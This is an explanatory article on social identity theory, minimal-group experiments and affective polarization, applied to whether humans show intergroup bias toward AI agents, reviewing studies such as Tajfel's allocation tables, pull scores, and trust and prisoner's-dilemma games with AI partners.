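# Social identity, intergroup bias and affective polarization between humans and AI systems

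## What are social identity, intergroup bias and affective polarization?

Social identity is the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to a group, such as a nation, a profession or a football club. Intergroup bias is the tendency to judge and treat members of one's own group (the ingroup) better than members of another group (the outgroup). Affective polarization is related to intergroup bias and refers to dislike and distrust between political camps, as distinct from disagreement over policy. Psychologists and political scientists developed all three ideas by studying how humans treat other humans. Whether the ideas also apply between humans and AI systems is a newer question, and it would matter most if AI systems ever gained some form of political standing.

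Suppose a city gave AI systems a few seats on the board that sets electricity rates. The AI members might want cheap power for data centres, while the residents might want lower household bills. Boards often bargain over such differences of interest. But residents might also start to oppose proposals because the AI members made them, and might even accept worse rates for themselves as long as the AI members got worse ones still. The AI members might do the same. A single vote could look identical in both situations, but a compromise on rates would settle the conflict of interests and do little to reduce the hostility between the groups. No AI system now votes, so any claim about how such a board would behave is extrapolated from laboratory experiments and from politics among humans.

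### Social identity theory

The standard account of why groups favour themselves comes from Tajfel and Turner's *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (1979). It responded to Muzafer Sherif's theory, based largely on studies of boys at holiday camps, that groups become hostile because they compete for things that only one of them can have. Tajfel and Turner agreed that conflicts of interest produce hostility, but they objected that Sherif's theory treated loyalty to the group as a by-product of the conflict. Experiments had already found that people favour their own group without any conflict of interest, even when assigned to groups at random.

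Tajfel and Turner's explanation has three steps. People sort themselves and others into categories. They then take part of their self-image from the categories they place themselves in, so a group's standing affects how its members feel about themselves. Because a group only has standing relative to other groups, people look for comparisons in which their own group does well. Tajfel and Turner called the resulting rivalry social competition, to distinguish it from realistic competition over something both sides want. Their example was a group that does not especially want higher pay but acts to stop another group's pay from catching up. They acknowledged that the example is not clear-cut, because a pay gap usually brings real advantages too.

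This happens only under certain conditions. People have to see the membership as part of who they are, not just be labeled as members by others. The groups also need to be comparable on something that matters to them, such as language in Wales or French Canada. Finally, the outgroup has to seem relevant for comparison, which depends partly on how similar and close it is. Few people feel diminished as humans because a crane can lift more than they can. An AI system that writes, argues and does the same office work as people is a much closer comparison, so the theory would predict that people feel a stronger urge to distinguish themselves from it. This prediction goes beyond the original theory, since Tajfel and Turner wrote only about human groups.

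Tajfel and Turner also placed social behaviour on a scale, from people dealing with each other purely as individuals, as old friends nearly do, to people dealing with each other purely as group members, like soldiers from opposing armies. Behaviour moves toward the group end when people believe that nobody can leave one group for the other. Humans and AI systems cannot switch groups, so in this respect at least, the division between them resembles those that are most dangerous according to the theory.

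The other part concerns status. Tajfel and Turner expected a dominant group that sees its superiority as legitimate to discriminate intensely when a lower group tries to change the ranking. Many people presumably regard human control of politics as legitimate, so a campaign for AI representation should provoke this reaction. A milder response is for a group that compares badly to change what it compares. Tajfel and Turner cite a study of children who had to build a hut with worse materials than a rival group. The children tended to add new constructions around the hut and compare those instead. People who lose to machines at chess may similarly decide, without harming the machines, that warmth or good judgement is what counts.

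### Which identity comes to mind

Everyone belongs to many groups, and social identity theory alone does not explain which membership will guide a person at a given moment. Turner and his students addressed this question in the 1980s with self-categorization theory. Its central concept is salience, which is how strongly a group membership is on a person's mind in a given situation.

*The Social Identity Perspective* (Hogg, Abrams and colleagues, 2004) describes the salience of a social category as the product of accessibility and fit. A category is accessible if a person uses it often and cares about it, or if something in the situation makes it obvious. Gender and race are often accessible in both ways. The person then checks whether the category accounts for who resembles whom (comparative fit) and whether people behave in line with the stereotype of their group (normative fit). If it doesn't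 fit, the person tries other categories, such as religion or profession, until one fits well enough. That category becomes salient, and the person starts to see others, and themselves, as interchangeable examples of a type.

A newcomer to the electricity board who knows that some members are AI systems can easily sort the members into humans and machines. If every AI member votes for the data centres and every human member votes against, these categories fit the votes, and the newcomer will probably keep using them. If two AI members side with the tenants and two with the factory owners, the human/machine distinction explains very little, and "tenants" against "owners" fits better. So by this theory, how members vote could matter as much as whether they are labelled as AI.

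Hogg and colleagues hold that only one identity is psychologically real in any given situation. Hornsey (2008), in *Social Identity Theory and Self-categorization Theory*, reports the objection that this view is too rigid for people who feel several loyalties at once. He also reports the complaint that the social identity approach as a whole has become broad enough to fit almost any experimental result.

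### "Human" as a group membership

Self-categorization theory already includes "human" as a level of identity. Hornsey describes three levels at which people see themselves: as individuals, as members of one human group in contrast to others, and as human beings. When one level becomes more salient, the others become less so.

Humans as a group have rarely had an outgroup that could talk back, since animals cannot. Perhaps for that reason, researchers have mostly treated "human" as a category that contains other groups. Hornsey (2008) counted work on forgiveness between groups among the first attempts to study what the human identity means to people. AI systems that converse could make humans one side of a rivalry. That might shrink the differences between nations or parties, since self-categorization theory predicts that narrower identities become less salient when a wider one becomes more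 salient. It might equally add one more division to the ones people already have.

People often cannot tell humans from AI, which limits how salient the line between them can become. In the text-based group tasks of *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), participants worked with AI teammates without being told which teammates were AI. They could not identify them above chance, even in groups of two humans and one AI, and often took fluent AI agents for humans and competent humans for AI. The dialogue contained enough information to separate the two with high accuracy, but participants did not use it. The human/machine line may therefore depend heavily on disclosure online, and a rule requiring AI systems to identify themselves would also make the category more accessible.

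People also apply other social categories to AI systems. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) covers earlier work in which the gender assigned to an AI agent affected people's decisions to cooperate with it. *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026), a study of AI job interviewers, cites earlier work in which users put more trust in AI agents that were both humanlike and members of the user's ingroup, so an AI system can apparently belong to a person's ingroup in some respect other than being human. According to the paper's reading of earlier research, such identity effects vary with how salient the identity is and what is at stake, and they are harder to predict in interviews.

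### Affective polarization and its measures

Political scientists used to measure polarization mainly as the distance between people's policy positions. In *Affect, Not Ideology*, Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes (2012) proposed measuring "the extent to which partisans view each other as a disliked out-group" instead. Partisans can be polarized in this sense even when they agree on much, as Mason (2015) suggested of the American electorate. Researchers still disagree about what causes the dislike. Proposed causes range from the alignment of party with race and religion to attack advertising.

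Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes based their definition of affective polarization on social identity theory, but they added the claim that a real group identity requires negative feeling toward opponents as well as positive feeling toward one's own side. The theory's founders, Tajfel and Turner, saw no reason to assume that distinguishing between groups is inherently a source of conflict. They pointed to work at Bristol suggesting that rating an outgroup lower differs from being hostile to it, and Hornsey notes the repeated criticism that the theory explains favouritism better than hostility. Tajfel and Turner's narrower reading looks better founded. If dislike came with group membership, a salient human/machine label would be most of what it takes to produce hostile politics, but on the narrower reading something further has to happen.

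Shoai (2025), in *Intergroup Hostility in the Public Sphere*, reviewed 458 studies of affective polarization and found that nearly a third applied the concept to divides other than political parties, including racial, religious and territorial ones. Neumann, a political communication researcher in Berlin, thinks this has made the term diffuse, and asks researchers to specify what is polarizing and along which identity. Extending the concept to humans and AI systems therefore has precedent, but it requires the same precision.

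The most common measure of affective polarization is the feeling thermometer. Respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 as neutral, and researchers subtract the rating of the other party from the rating of the respondent's own. Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues (2019) report in *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* that the American gap grew from about 23 degrees in 1978 to about 41 in 2016, driven by colder ratings of the other party. Between 2012 and 2016 the gap narrowed because people cooled toward their own party. The gap alone can mislead, because someone who rates their own party 90 and the other 50 has the same score as someone who rates them 60 and 20, but only the second person dislikes the other party.

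Social distance questions ask how close a relationship people would accept with a member of the other group. In the best-known version, respondents say how they would feel if their child married a supporter of the other party. In 1960, about 4 or 5 percent of Americans were displeased at the idea, and by 2010 a third of Democrats and half of Republicans were. The answer options changed in between, from a choice of pleased, displeased or no difference to a scale running from very unhappy to very happy, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. In a 2018 study by Klar and colleagues, opposition fell sharply when respondents learned that the future spouse hardly cared about politics. Some respondents seem to have been dreading political conversation, so the question doesn't measure only hostility toward the other party.

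Other researchers study how people divide money. In a trust game, one player receives a sum and may send part of it to another. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the recipient decides how much to return, so the amount sent is a measure of trust. In a dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has no say. When players know each other's party, they give more to their own side and less to the other. Another experiment asked people to choose between two scholarship applicants with similar grades, and about 80 percent of partisans chose the applicant from their own party. Even when the other party's applicant had clearly better grades, the chance of a partisan choosing that applicant never rose above 30 percent. Yet the 2019 review also concludes that partisan dislike has not reached the level of overt discrimination as social psychologists understand it. That conclusion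 is hard to reconcile with these results unless rewarding one's own side is treated as different from harming the other.

Economic games can't show long-term trends in partisanship, because nobody ran them on voters in the 1970s. But they are better suited than feeling thermometers to comparing humans with AI systems, because allocating money is the same kind of act whoever does it. A language model will produce a thermometer rating on request, but it is unclear what feeling, if any, the number reflects.

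### From a label to a hostile bloc

In everyday speech, "us and them" can refer to any of four stages, which the electricity board can illustrate. The first is labelling, when members know who is human and who is AI and have that fact in mind. The second is favouritism, when a human member gives households somewhat better terms than a fair split would, without wishing the AI members any harm. The third is hostility, when a member wants the other side to lose and, for example, backs a plan that hurts the AI systems and gains households nothing. The fourth is a hostile bloc, when the human members act together on that hostility at meeting after meeting and are willing to accept losses to hold the AI members back. The AI members could go through the same stages.

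Each stage needs its own evidence, because one can occur without the next. Hornsey describes studies from the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s that found only a weak and inconsistent link between how strongly people identified with a group and how much they favoured it. A survey in which most people call themselves human first would therefore be weak evidence of how they would treat a machine. Favouritism can also exist without ill will. A low rating on a feeling thermometer is closer to hostility, but many people dislike a group and leave it alone. Even open hostility remains individual until somebody organizes it, which usually takes leaders and an issue to fight over. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can detect favouritism or hostility, but it is unlikely to detect an organized bloc.

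Some behaviour is hard to classify as hostility. Psychologists use the term maximum differentiation for choosing the largest advantage over another group, even when one's own group gains less as a result. This looks like hostility because it keeps the other group lower, but the motive may be only to come out ahead.

### AI as a product and AI systems as group members

People who say they dislike AI may mean two different things. Some dislike a product and the company that sells it. They object to a nearby data centre, or to the software their employer bought to replace them. Their quarrel is with other humans, and it might end if a public body ran the same system on better terms. Others object to AI systems as such, and would not want one on the electricity board even if no company stood behind it. Only this second attitude treats the difference between humans and machines as a boundary between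 groups. The first could still fuel a large political movement, but the conflict would be between groups of people.

Design probably influences which attitude a system attracts. *Skin-Deep Bias* argues that faces, voices and names can trigger the same categorical thinking that people apply to human groups. A chatbot with a name and a voice is far more likely to trigger this response than a program that scores loan applications out of sight. Whether AI systems count as a group also depends on how they see themselves, because Tajfel and Turner's criteria require that members define themselves as members and that others do so too. Humans can define AI systems as a group, but that meets only the second requirement.

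Surveys can easily blur this distinction. Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes could not tell whether respondents rating "Democrats" or "the Democratic Party" had voters or party leaders in mind. Similarly, if a respondent gives "AI" 20 degrees out of 100 on a feeling thermometer, the rating could reflect feelings about a chatbot or about the billionaire who owns it.

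## What did the minimal-group experiments find?

A survey cannot easily separate a group's label from its history, its leaders or the company behind it. In the late 1960s Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, isolated the label in the laboratory by removing everything that normally accounts for group loyalty, such as contact between members, a shared past and competing interests. Participants knew only that there were two groups and that they belonged to one of them. Psychologists call a group with a trivial or random basis a minimal group. Tajfel described the first results for general readers in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (1970), and Tajfel, Billig and colleagues gave the full account in *Social Categorization and Intergroup Behaviour* (1971).

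### How the experiments worked

The first participants were 64 schoolboys aged 14 and 15, who came to the laboratory eight at a time. They estimated the number of dots in clusters shown on a screen. An experimenter then told each boy privately that he was an overestimator or an underestimator, but had actually assigned the boys to these groups at random. In a later experiment, 48 boys said which abstract paintings they preferred, and the experimenter then told each boy that he was in the "Klee group" or the "Kandinsky group", again assigned at random.

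Each boy then sat alone with a booklet of tables. Every table showed possible payments to two other boys, and he had to choose one column. He knew the recipients only by code number and group name. They could both be from his own group, both from the other group, or one from each. He never awarded anything to himself. Each point was worth a tenth of a penny, and he knew he would collect whatever the other boys awarded him.

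The boys were schoolmates, but the code numbers kept them from knowing which recipients were their friends and rewarding them. They also had no direct financial reason to favour their own group, since their choices never changed their own payment. The format is easy to adapt, and researchers have since used AI systems both as recipients and as choosers.

When both recipients came from the same group, choices clustered around an even split. When they came from different groups, most boys gave more to the member of their own group. One possible explanation was that the boys liked people who seemed to share their taste in art. Tajfel and Turner report that Billig and Tajfel tested this in 1973 by telling participants that their groups were random. Participants still favoured their own group, and the random label had a stronger effect than being told that another person had similar preferences.

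### Reading an allocation table

Some of the tables put different motives in conflict. In the best-known one, the payments to both recipients rise from left to right, but the outgroup member's payment rises twice as fast. Participants saw only the two rows of payments. The last two rows below are calculated from those payments.

| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
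| Ingroup member gets | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Outgroup member gets | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
| Ingroup lead | +6 | +5 | +4 | +3 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −6 |
| Total | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 20 | 23 | 26 | 29 | 32 | 35 | 38 | 41 | 44 |

Someone who cares about fairness will choose column 7, where both recipients get 13. Someone who wants the ingroup member to earn as much as possible will choose column 13, even though the outgroup member then earns six points more. Column 13 also has the largest total, so someone who wants to maximize the combined payout will choose it too.

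Column 1 is maximum differentiation. The ingroup member gets 7 points, 6 more than the outgroup member but 12 fewer than the maximum available, so someone who only wanted to get the most points for their own group would not choose it.

This table cannot show whether a person who chose column 13 wanted more for their own group or more for everyone. Those motives can be separated with a table in which, from left to right, the ingroup member's payment falls from 19 to 7 while the outgroup member's rises from 1 to 25. The left end has the highest ingroup payment and the ingroup's widest lead, but the total grows from 20 to 32 toward the right. Only a person who cares about the total or the outgroup has a reason to move right.

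Tajfel, Billig and colleagues found that the size of the total payout had no significant effect on how the boys divided the money. The profit of the boys' own group did have an effect, but the clearest effect came from their attempts to maximize the gap between the groups, even when this cost their own group money.

### How pull scores work

A single choice is hard to interpret, because a person who picks column 4 may want the ingroup to be ahead or may just prefer the left side of the page. Researchers therefore present each table twice, with the rows swapped the second time. In the swapped version, the ingroup member gets the payments from 1 to 25 and the outgroup member gets those from 7 to 19. Column 13 now has the widest ingroup lead, the highest ingroup payment and the largest total.

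A pull score measures how far one motive draws a person away from another. Blank (2003), in *Identifying Dominant Allocation Strategies of Individuals in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, gives a worked example. Each choice gets a score from 0 to 12, which is the number of steps it goes toward a given goal. Suppose a participant picks column 11 in the swapped table. That is 10 steps toward every goal at once. In the original table she picks column 4, which is 3 steps toward the highest payments and 9 steps toward the widest lead. The calculation is then:

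- Pull of the widest lead on the highest payments: 10 − 3 = 7
- Pull of the highest payments on the widest lead: 10 − 9 = 1

She went 10 steps toward the highest payments when this also put her group ahead, but only 3 when it put her group behind. The difference of 7 measures how much she cared about being ahead. The other score is only 1 because her pursuit of a lead barely changed when it became expensive.

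Each score can run from −12 to +12, and a negative score means the person pursued the opposite goal. The sizes of the two scores can't add up to more than 12. Blank subtracts their total from 12 and treats the remainder as the pull of fairness, which is 4 for this participant. Someone who picks the middle column both times scores 6 − 6 = 0 on both pulls and gets the full 12 for fairness. Random choices can also produce a high fairness score, so that score is the least trustworthy of the three.

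### How large the effect is, and who shows it

Most studies report average pull scores, which can hide differences between people. A moderate average pull toward the widest lead could mean that everybody leans a little that way, or that a few people lean strongly and the rest not at all. Blank ran a standard minimal-group experiment with 32 people and classified each by their strongest motive, splitting ties between categories, so some counts contain halves. On the table above and its swapped version, fairness was the strongest motive for 15.5 people and the widest ingroup lead for 7. Another 2 people maximised the *outgroup's* lead, one went for the largest total, and 6.5 mostly chose small payments for everybody. The average pull toward an ingroup lead was 0.67 out of 12, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

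Blank's sample was small, and he used shortened tables with seven columns, but his results make the famous finding look rather different. A sizeable minority of people gave up money to get ahead, and the average would have nearly hidden them.

*Deconstructing Bias in Social Preferences Reveals Groupy and Not-Groupy Behavior* (2020), by Rachel Kranton and colleagues, found a similar split with a different method. The same people divided money in minimal groups and in groups based on political leaning. Some changed how they divided money according to the recipient's group, and others did not. Members of political parties showed more bias than independents who held the same opinions, in the minimal groups as well as the political ones. This suggests that people who respond strongly to any group division are more likely to join a party. If so, the people who would react most to a human/machine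 label might be those who are already strong partisans, though Kranton's data alone are not enough to establish this.

In *Group Identity and Social Preferences* (2009), Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Li measured the effect in games with larger consequences. They formed groups by taste in paintings, then had people play a series of short games for money. When participants were earning more than the other player, they showed 47 percent more concern for that player's earnings if the two belonged to the same group. When they were earning less, they showed 93 percent less envy toward a member of their own group. They were also 19 percent more likely to reward a fellow member for good behaviour and 13 percent less likely to punish one for bad behaviour. The envy result helps in understanding Tajfel's table, because column 13 requires a participant to let somebody else come out ahead, and people apparently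 accept this much more easily when the other person is in their own group.

*Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined 212 studies and found that people cooperated modestly more with ingroup than with outgroup members, on average by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.32). At that size, a random person playing with an ingroup member would be more cooperative than a random person playing with an outgroup member about 59 percent of the time. *In-group favouritism and out-group discrimination in naturally occurring groups* (Abbink and Harris, 2019) notes that some economic experiments did not find the effect when decisions involved real money.

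*Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, summarises a 2017 review by Pechar and Kranton of more than four decades of minimal-group experiments. Bias increased when experimenters told participants that they had chosen their group or shared its fate, drew attention to loyalty or competition, or presented the outgroup as immoral. It decreased when experimenters emphasised equality. Most participants were middle-class university students in rich countries, but a 2025 study in 20 countries by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup found favouritism in all of them, and its strength varied widely.

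### Why people favour an arbitrary group

The explanation that would most weaken the findings is that participants were trying to please the experimenter. A boy who is told he is in the Klee group and given a booklet that mentions groups on every page may conclude that groups are supposed to matter. Tajfel and Turner replied that, in interviews afterwards, participants had no shared idea of the right way to behave. Only a tiny minority had guessed the hypothesis, and not all of those had acted on it. Tajfel also asked why a hint about groups should lead people to compete, when they could just as easily have read it as a hint to share equally or to get the largest total from the experimenter. This is a good reply to the claim that the experiments show nothing, but participants may still have brought a rule from ordinary life, that one looks after one's own side. The review's results on loyalty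 and equality fit that idea well.

Tajfel and Turner attribute the favouritism to social competition, in which people raise their group's standing to feel better about themselves. The two groups could be compared only on money, so participants used it to put their own group ahead. Several experiments support this explanation. Turner and Brown (1976) had children divide payments between their own group and another one. The children's strongest aim was to give their own group the widest lead, and when they could choose between favouritism and fairness, they were less fair to a relevant comparison group than to an irrelevant one. In another study, Turner had 144 male students discuss an issue in groups of three and then rate how well each group had done. He told them that the task measured verbal intelligence. Arts students, who believed that verbal intelligence was important for them, rated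 their own groups more generously than science students did. Expected payment does not explain either result.

The self-esteem explanation has weaker support. Experimenters in the 1980s found that merely dividing people into groups could lower their self-esteem, and that favouring the ingroup restored it while just completing a task did not. But if people discriminated to raise their self-esteem, those with low self-esteem should discriminate more. Rubin and Hewstone (1998) reviewed the evidence in *Social Identity Theory's Self-Esteem Hypothesis* and found little support for that prediction. Favouring their group may well make people feel better even if that isn't why they do it.

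A rival explanation is expected reciprocity. Each boy knew that other boys were filling in the same booklets and that his own payment depended on them. If he expected members of his group to look after each other, he might have thought it fair, and perhaps prudent, to do the same. Two experiments tested this directly. In *Raising the Minimum in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, Karp, Jin and colleagues (1993) told some participants that they would receive a fixed payment whatever the others decided, and the favouritism disappeared. In the dictator game in Yamagishi and Mifune's *Does Shared Group Membership Promote Altruism?* (2008), players gave more to an ingroup member when both knew each other's group, but not when only the giver knew. Balliet and colleagues' meta-analysis supports this explanation, since it found stronger favouritism when people's outcomes depended on each other and when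 everyone knew who belonged to which group.

Each of these explanations fits some of the evidence poorly. A person who wants to put their group ahead should do so whether or not the recipient knows who they are, so Tajfel and Turner's explanation does not easily account for Yamagishi and Mifune's result. But reciprocity cannot easily explain column 1. A boy who expects favours from his group should give its members the maximum of 19 points, and he gains nothing by giving them 7. Most plausibly, both motives are real and produce different behaviour. Reciprocity would explain the mild and widespread favouritism, and the wish to be ahead would explain the smaller number of people who accept fewer points for their own group to widen the gap. No single experiment has shown this, however.

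If favouritism rests on reciprocity, people should favour humans over machines only as long as they expect humans, but not machines, to return the favour. Experience could change that expectation. If favouritism rests instead on a wish for humans to stay ahead of machines, it would not depend on how considerate the machines were.

Familiarity is a third possible explanation for the bias. People tend to like what they have encountered often, and they usually encounter their own group more than others. In *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025) tested whether familiarity alone could produce bias by simulating learners with no evolutionary past and no culture. They trained eight red and eight blue software agents to play a coordination game in which two agents earned more if they had collected similar resources. Colour had no effect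 on the rewards. The agents spent part of their training only with agents of their own colour and the rest in mixed groups.

When the researchers then let an agent choose between a red and a blue partner, it tended to choose its own colour. The bias was largest in agents that had never met the other colour and faded with experience in agents that had. A wall that let the two colours see each other but not interact kept the bias at its maximum. The bias vanished when the researchers arranged the environment so that agents mostly met the other colour. Making the two colours look more alike also reduced it.

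This shows that bias can arise from ordinary learning, without a need for self-esteem or a special instinct for groups. Learning explains Tajfel's results less well, because his boys had no more experience with "overestimators" than with "underestimators". Köster and colleagues suggest that people bring habits into the laboratory that they learned from real groups. This is possible, but their simulation does not test it. They also measured whom an agent approached, not how it divided money.

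### How much hostility was there?

In Tajfel's design, the same choice can come from favouring one's own group or from wishing the other group ill. A boy who gives 10 points to a member of his own group and 7 to a member of the other may like the first recipient or dislike the second. Tajfel and Turner mention one result that looks more like ill will. When participants divided money between two members of the same group, they chose options closer to the largest total for ingroup members than for outgroup members, although giving the outgroup members more would have taken nothing from the ingroup. This result is also ambiguous, because a person who only wants their group to end up ahead overall would do the same.

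A cleaner test lets people help their own group without affecting the other one. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in a paper on "in-group love" and "out-group hate", gave money to players in small groups. Players could keep it, put it into a pool that benefited their own group, or put it into one that benefited their own group equally and also took money from the other group. Harming the other group cost nothing extra, but players mostly used the pool that didn't harm it. Letting group members talk beforehand increased cooperation within the group but not competition with the other group.

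Another solution is to include people who belong to neither group. Abbink and Harris did this in Bangkok in 2010, with 466 students. Each participant divided 15,000 baht (about $500, almost three times the average monthly salary) between three groups of around 20 people and themselves. The experimenters paid out one randomly drawn decision in each session. In one version, the groups were "group A", "group B" and people who belonged to neither. Giving one's own group more than the unattached people counted as favouritism, and giving the other group less than the unattached people counted as discrimination.

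A bare label was enough to make more than half of the participants favour their own group (59 percent in group A and 54 percent in group B), usually by a small amount. But most participants gave the other group exactly as much as they gave the unattached people (72 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B). Only 8 percent of group A and 5 percent of group B gave it less, while 20 and 15 percent gave it more.

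These figures probably make the participants look a little more even-handed than they were, because anyone who kept all the money counts as having treated the groups equally. Across the whole experiment, 35 of the 466 participants kept it all. The neutral category may also have made the two groups seem less like rivals. *The minimal group paradigm*, which describes itself as preliminary work, compared two groups with three. It found no discrimination with three and proposed that a third group weakens the sense of "us versus them". The design best suited to measuring hostility might therefore also reduce it. That can't be the full explanation in Bangkok, where favouritism persisted despite the neutral category.

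Hostility should show most clearly when people hand out harm. In *Positive-Negative Asymmetry in Social Discrimination* (1998), Amélie Mummendey and Sabine Otten reviewed experiments in which participants distributed unpleasant things, such as bursts of loud noise, instead of money. Participants favoured their own group less than usual, or not at all. The favouritism tended to return when a group was small or had low status, so people may need a sense of grievance before they will shift harm onto others. However, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues had already reported that boys favoured their own group when distributing penalties as well as rewards, and according to Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, the 2017 review found few studies that confirm the asymmetry and others that do not.

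People seem slightly readier to punish an outgroup member who has treated them badly. Loustau, Glassman and colleagues, in *The impact of group membership on punishment versus partner rejection*, assigned 659 Americans to "Team Cat" or "Team Owl" based on a word puzzle. After another player decided how to split a dollar, some participants could raise or lower that player's pay by up to 30 cents at no cost to themselves. On average, they took about 3 cents from outgroup players and 1 cent from ingroup players. The other player's selfishness made a much larger difference than their team did. Other participants could instead refuse to play with the same person again, and they rejected ingroup and outgroup players equally often. But the replacement always came from the rejected player's team, so nobody could avoid the outgroup this way.

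Drawing on the earlier part of this research, Marilynn Brewer argued in *The Psychology of Prejudice* (1999) that attachment to one's own group does not depend on negative attitudes toward others, and that a lot of discrimination comes from preferential treatment of insiders. This can still do serious damage, since a person can lose a job to somebody's friend even if nobody dislikes them. But Brewer thought that hostility needs further conditions, such as a belief in the group's moral superiority, a sense of threat, or politicians who gain from stirring up conflict.

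The other half of the Bangkok experiment fits her view. In that version, Abbink and Harris told participants which recipients supported the Red Shirts or the Yellow Shirts, rival movements that had recently clashed violently. 45 percent of Red supporters and 52 percent of Yellow supporters gave the rival camp less than they gave neutral people, compared with 8 and 5 percent in the artificial groups. About as many supporters still treated rivals and neutrals alike, even during a national political crisis.

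## Do people discriminate against AI agents simply because they are machines?

The human/machine label falls somewhere between the artificial and the political labels of the Bangkok experiment. People have opinions about AI before they enter a laboratory, so the label isn't arbitrary, but humans and AI systems have no history as rival groups. Some researchers have asked people to hand out money to an AI agent at no cost to themselves, while others have used games in which treating an AI agent well costs the player money. The two kinds of experiment seem to produce different results.

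### Handing out money to an AI agent

*Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans* (Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues, 2025) is the closest equivalent to Tajfel's experiment with an AI recipient. The researchers recruited 500 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Participants saw a cloud of 20 to 70 dots for 1.5 seconds and said whether it contained more or fewer dots than a reference number. The reference number was always the true number, so neither answer was right. The researchers then told participants that another agent had already done the same task. About half were told the agent was a human and the rest that it was an AI, but both agents were fictional.

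Unlike Tajfel, the researchers did not form any teams. Two of them, Deschrijver and Ramsey, had found in an earlier study that people divide money unequally even without teams when the other person has given a different answer from theirs. In the new experiment, each participant filled in 12 payment tables for one agent. One row showed the agent's payment if it had given the same answer as the participant, and the other showed its payment if it had given the opposite answer. Participants never learned which answer the agent had given. Zhuang and colleagues preregistered the prediction that people would discriminate more against the AI agent than against the human.

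Contrary to the prediction, participants assigned more points to an agent that agreed with them to the same extent whether the agents were human or AI. The researchers calculated three pull scores, which measure how strongly one strategy for assigning points influenced participants' choices when it competed with another. Each score could range from −12 to 12. For AI agents, favouring the agreeing agent had an average pull of 3.5 against maximising the total and 3.0 against paying both agents equally. Maximising the gap between an agreeing and a disagreeing agent had an average pull of 1.3 against giving the highest payments. The scores for human agents were almost identical. The estimated difference between the human and AI conditions was 0.047, with a 95 percent interval from −0.52 to 0.606, and the sample was large enough to detect even a small difference.

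Participants who trusted AI less, or knew less about it, did not have higher pull scores either. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because participants were fairly positive about AI to begin with, at about 5 on a 7-point scale, and that the questionnaire may have missed attitudes people don't express. They also refer to a theory from the 1990s, often called "computers are social actors", according to which people apply social rules to machines out of habit, especially when they know little about the machine. In this study, participants saw the AI agent only as a name on a screen.

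### What the scores cannot detect

Zhuang and colleagues conclude that discrimination depends mainly on disagreement and much less on who the other agent is. They have good evidence that people penalise disagreement equally in humans and machines. But a pull score measures only how payments change with agreement, so it might not change if people gave AI agents less money whatever the agents answered.

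The worked example from the previous section shows why. The participant chose column 11 in the swapped table and column 4 in the original, and scored 10 − 3 = 7 for the pull of the widest lead. Suppose she wants an AI agent to have less and goes three columns further left each time, to columns 8 and 1. Her score is still 7 (7 − 0), but the agent's total over the two tables falls by 9 points, from 31 to 22 if it agreed with her and from 24 to 15 if it disagreed. Zhuang and colleagues used an adapted version of these tables but calculated the scores the same way. They compared pull scores, not the total points that human and AI agents received. They have published their data, so somebody could compare the totals.

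A second gap in the design is that each participant dealt with a single agent, so nobody had to choose between a human and a machine. This probably made the human/machine distinction less salient, because participants who met an AI agent had no human agent to compare it with. The researchers also alternated the human and AI conditions by day instead of randomly assigning each participant. That matters less, but it is a weaker safeguard against differences between the two samples.

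The experiment therefore leaves open whether people would pay an AI agent less than a human, but it does suggest that they react to a machine's opinions much as they react to a person's. Tobias Wingen and colleagues found something similar with real products in four studies with 1,752 people in the United States and Germany, according to an abstract in *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026), the programme of a European Association of Social Psychology meeting. Participants trusted a language model more when they thought its political views resembled their own, and changing the model's supposed ideology changed their trust.

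### Games in which cooperation costs money

In economic games, players have to give something up to treat their partner well. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues) compared 600 participants in Japan with 604 Americans from an earlier study. Each participant played one game once, knowing whether the other player was a human or an AI agent. Both sets of data predate the release of ChatGPT, since the Japanese data were collected in the summer of 2021 and the American results were published earlier that year.

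Some participants played a trust game. The first player can either end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player either gives both players 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. The extra 30 points were worth about 60 cents. Other participants played a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

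The researchers told participants that the AI agent "is being developed to be sensitive to outcomes of its decisions" in a way similar to humans. The agent cooperated as often as human players had in the same role. The table shows how often participants cooperated. The last row comes from a British experiment described below.

| Game and role | Country | With a human | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
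| Trust game, first player | United States | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, first player | Japan | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, second player | United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust game, second player | Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Japan | 41% | 42% |
| Prisoner's dilemma with gender labels | United Kingdom | 51% | 48% |

The American second players stand out because two thirds of them took all the money when their partner was an AI agent, while only a quarter did so when it was a human. They already knew that their partner had cooperated, so they had nothing to fear from it. As first players, Americans trusted the AI agent at least as readily as a human, so they seem to have considered it reliable but thought it acceptable to cheat.

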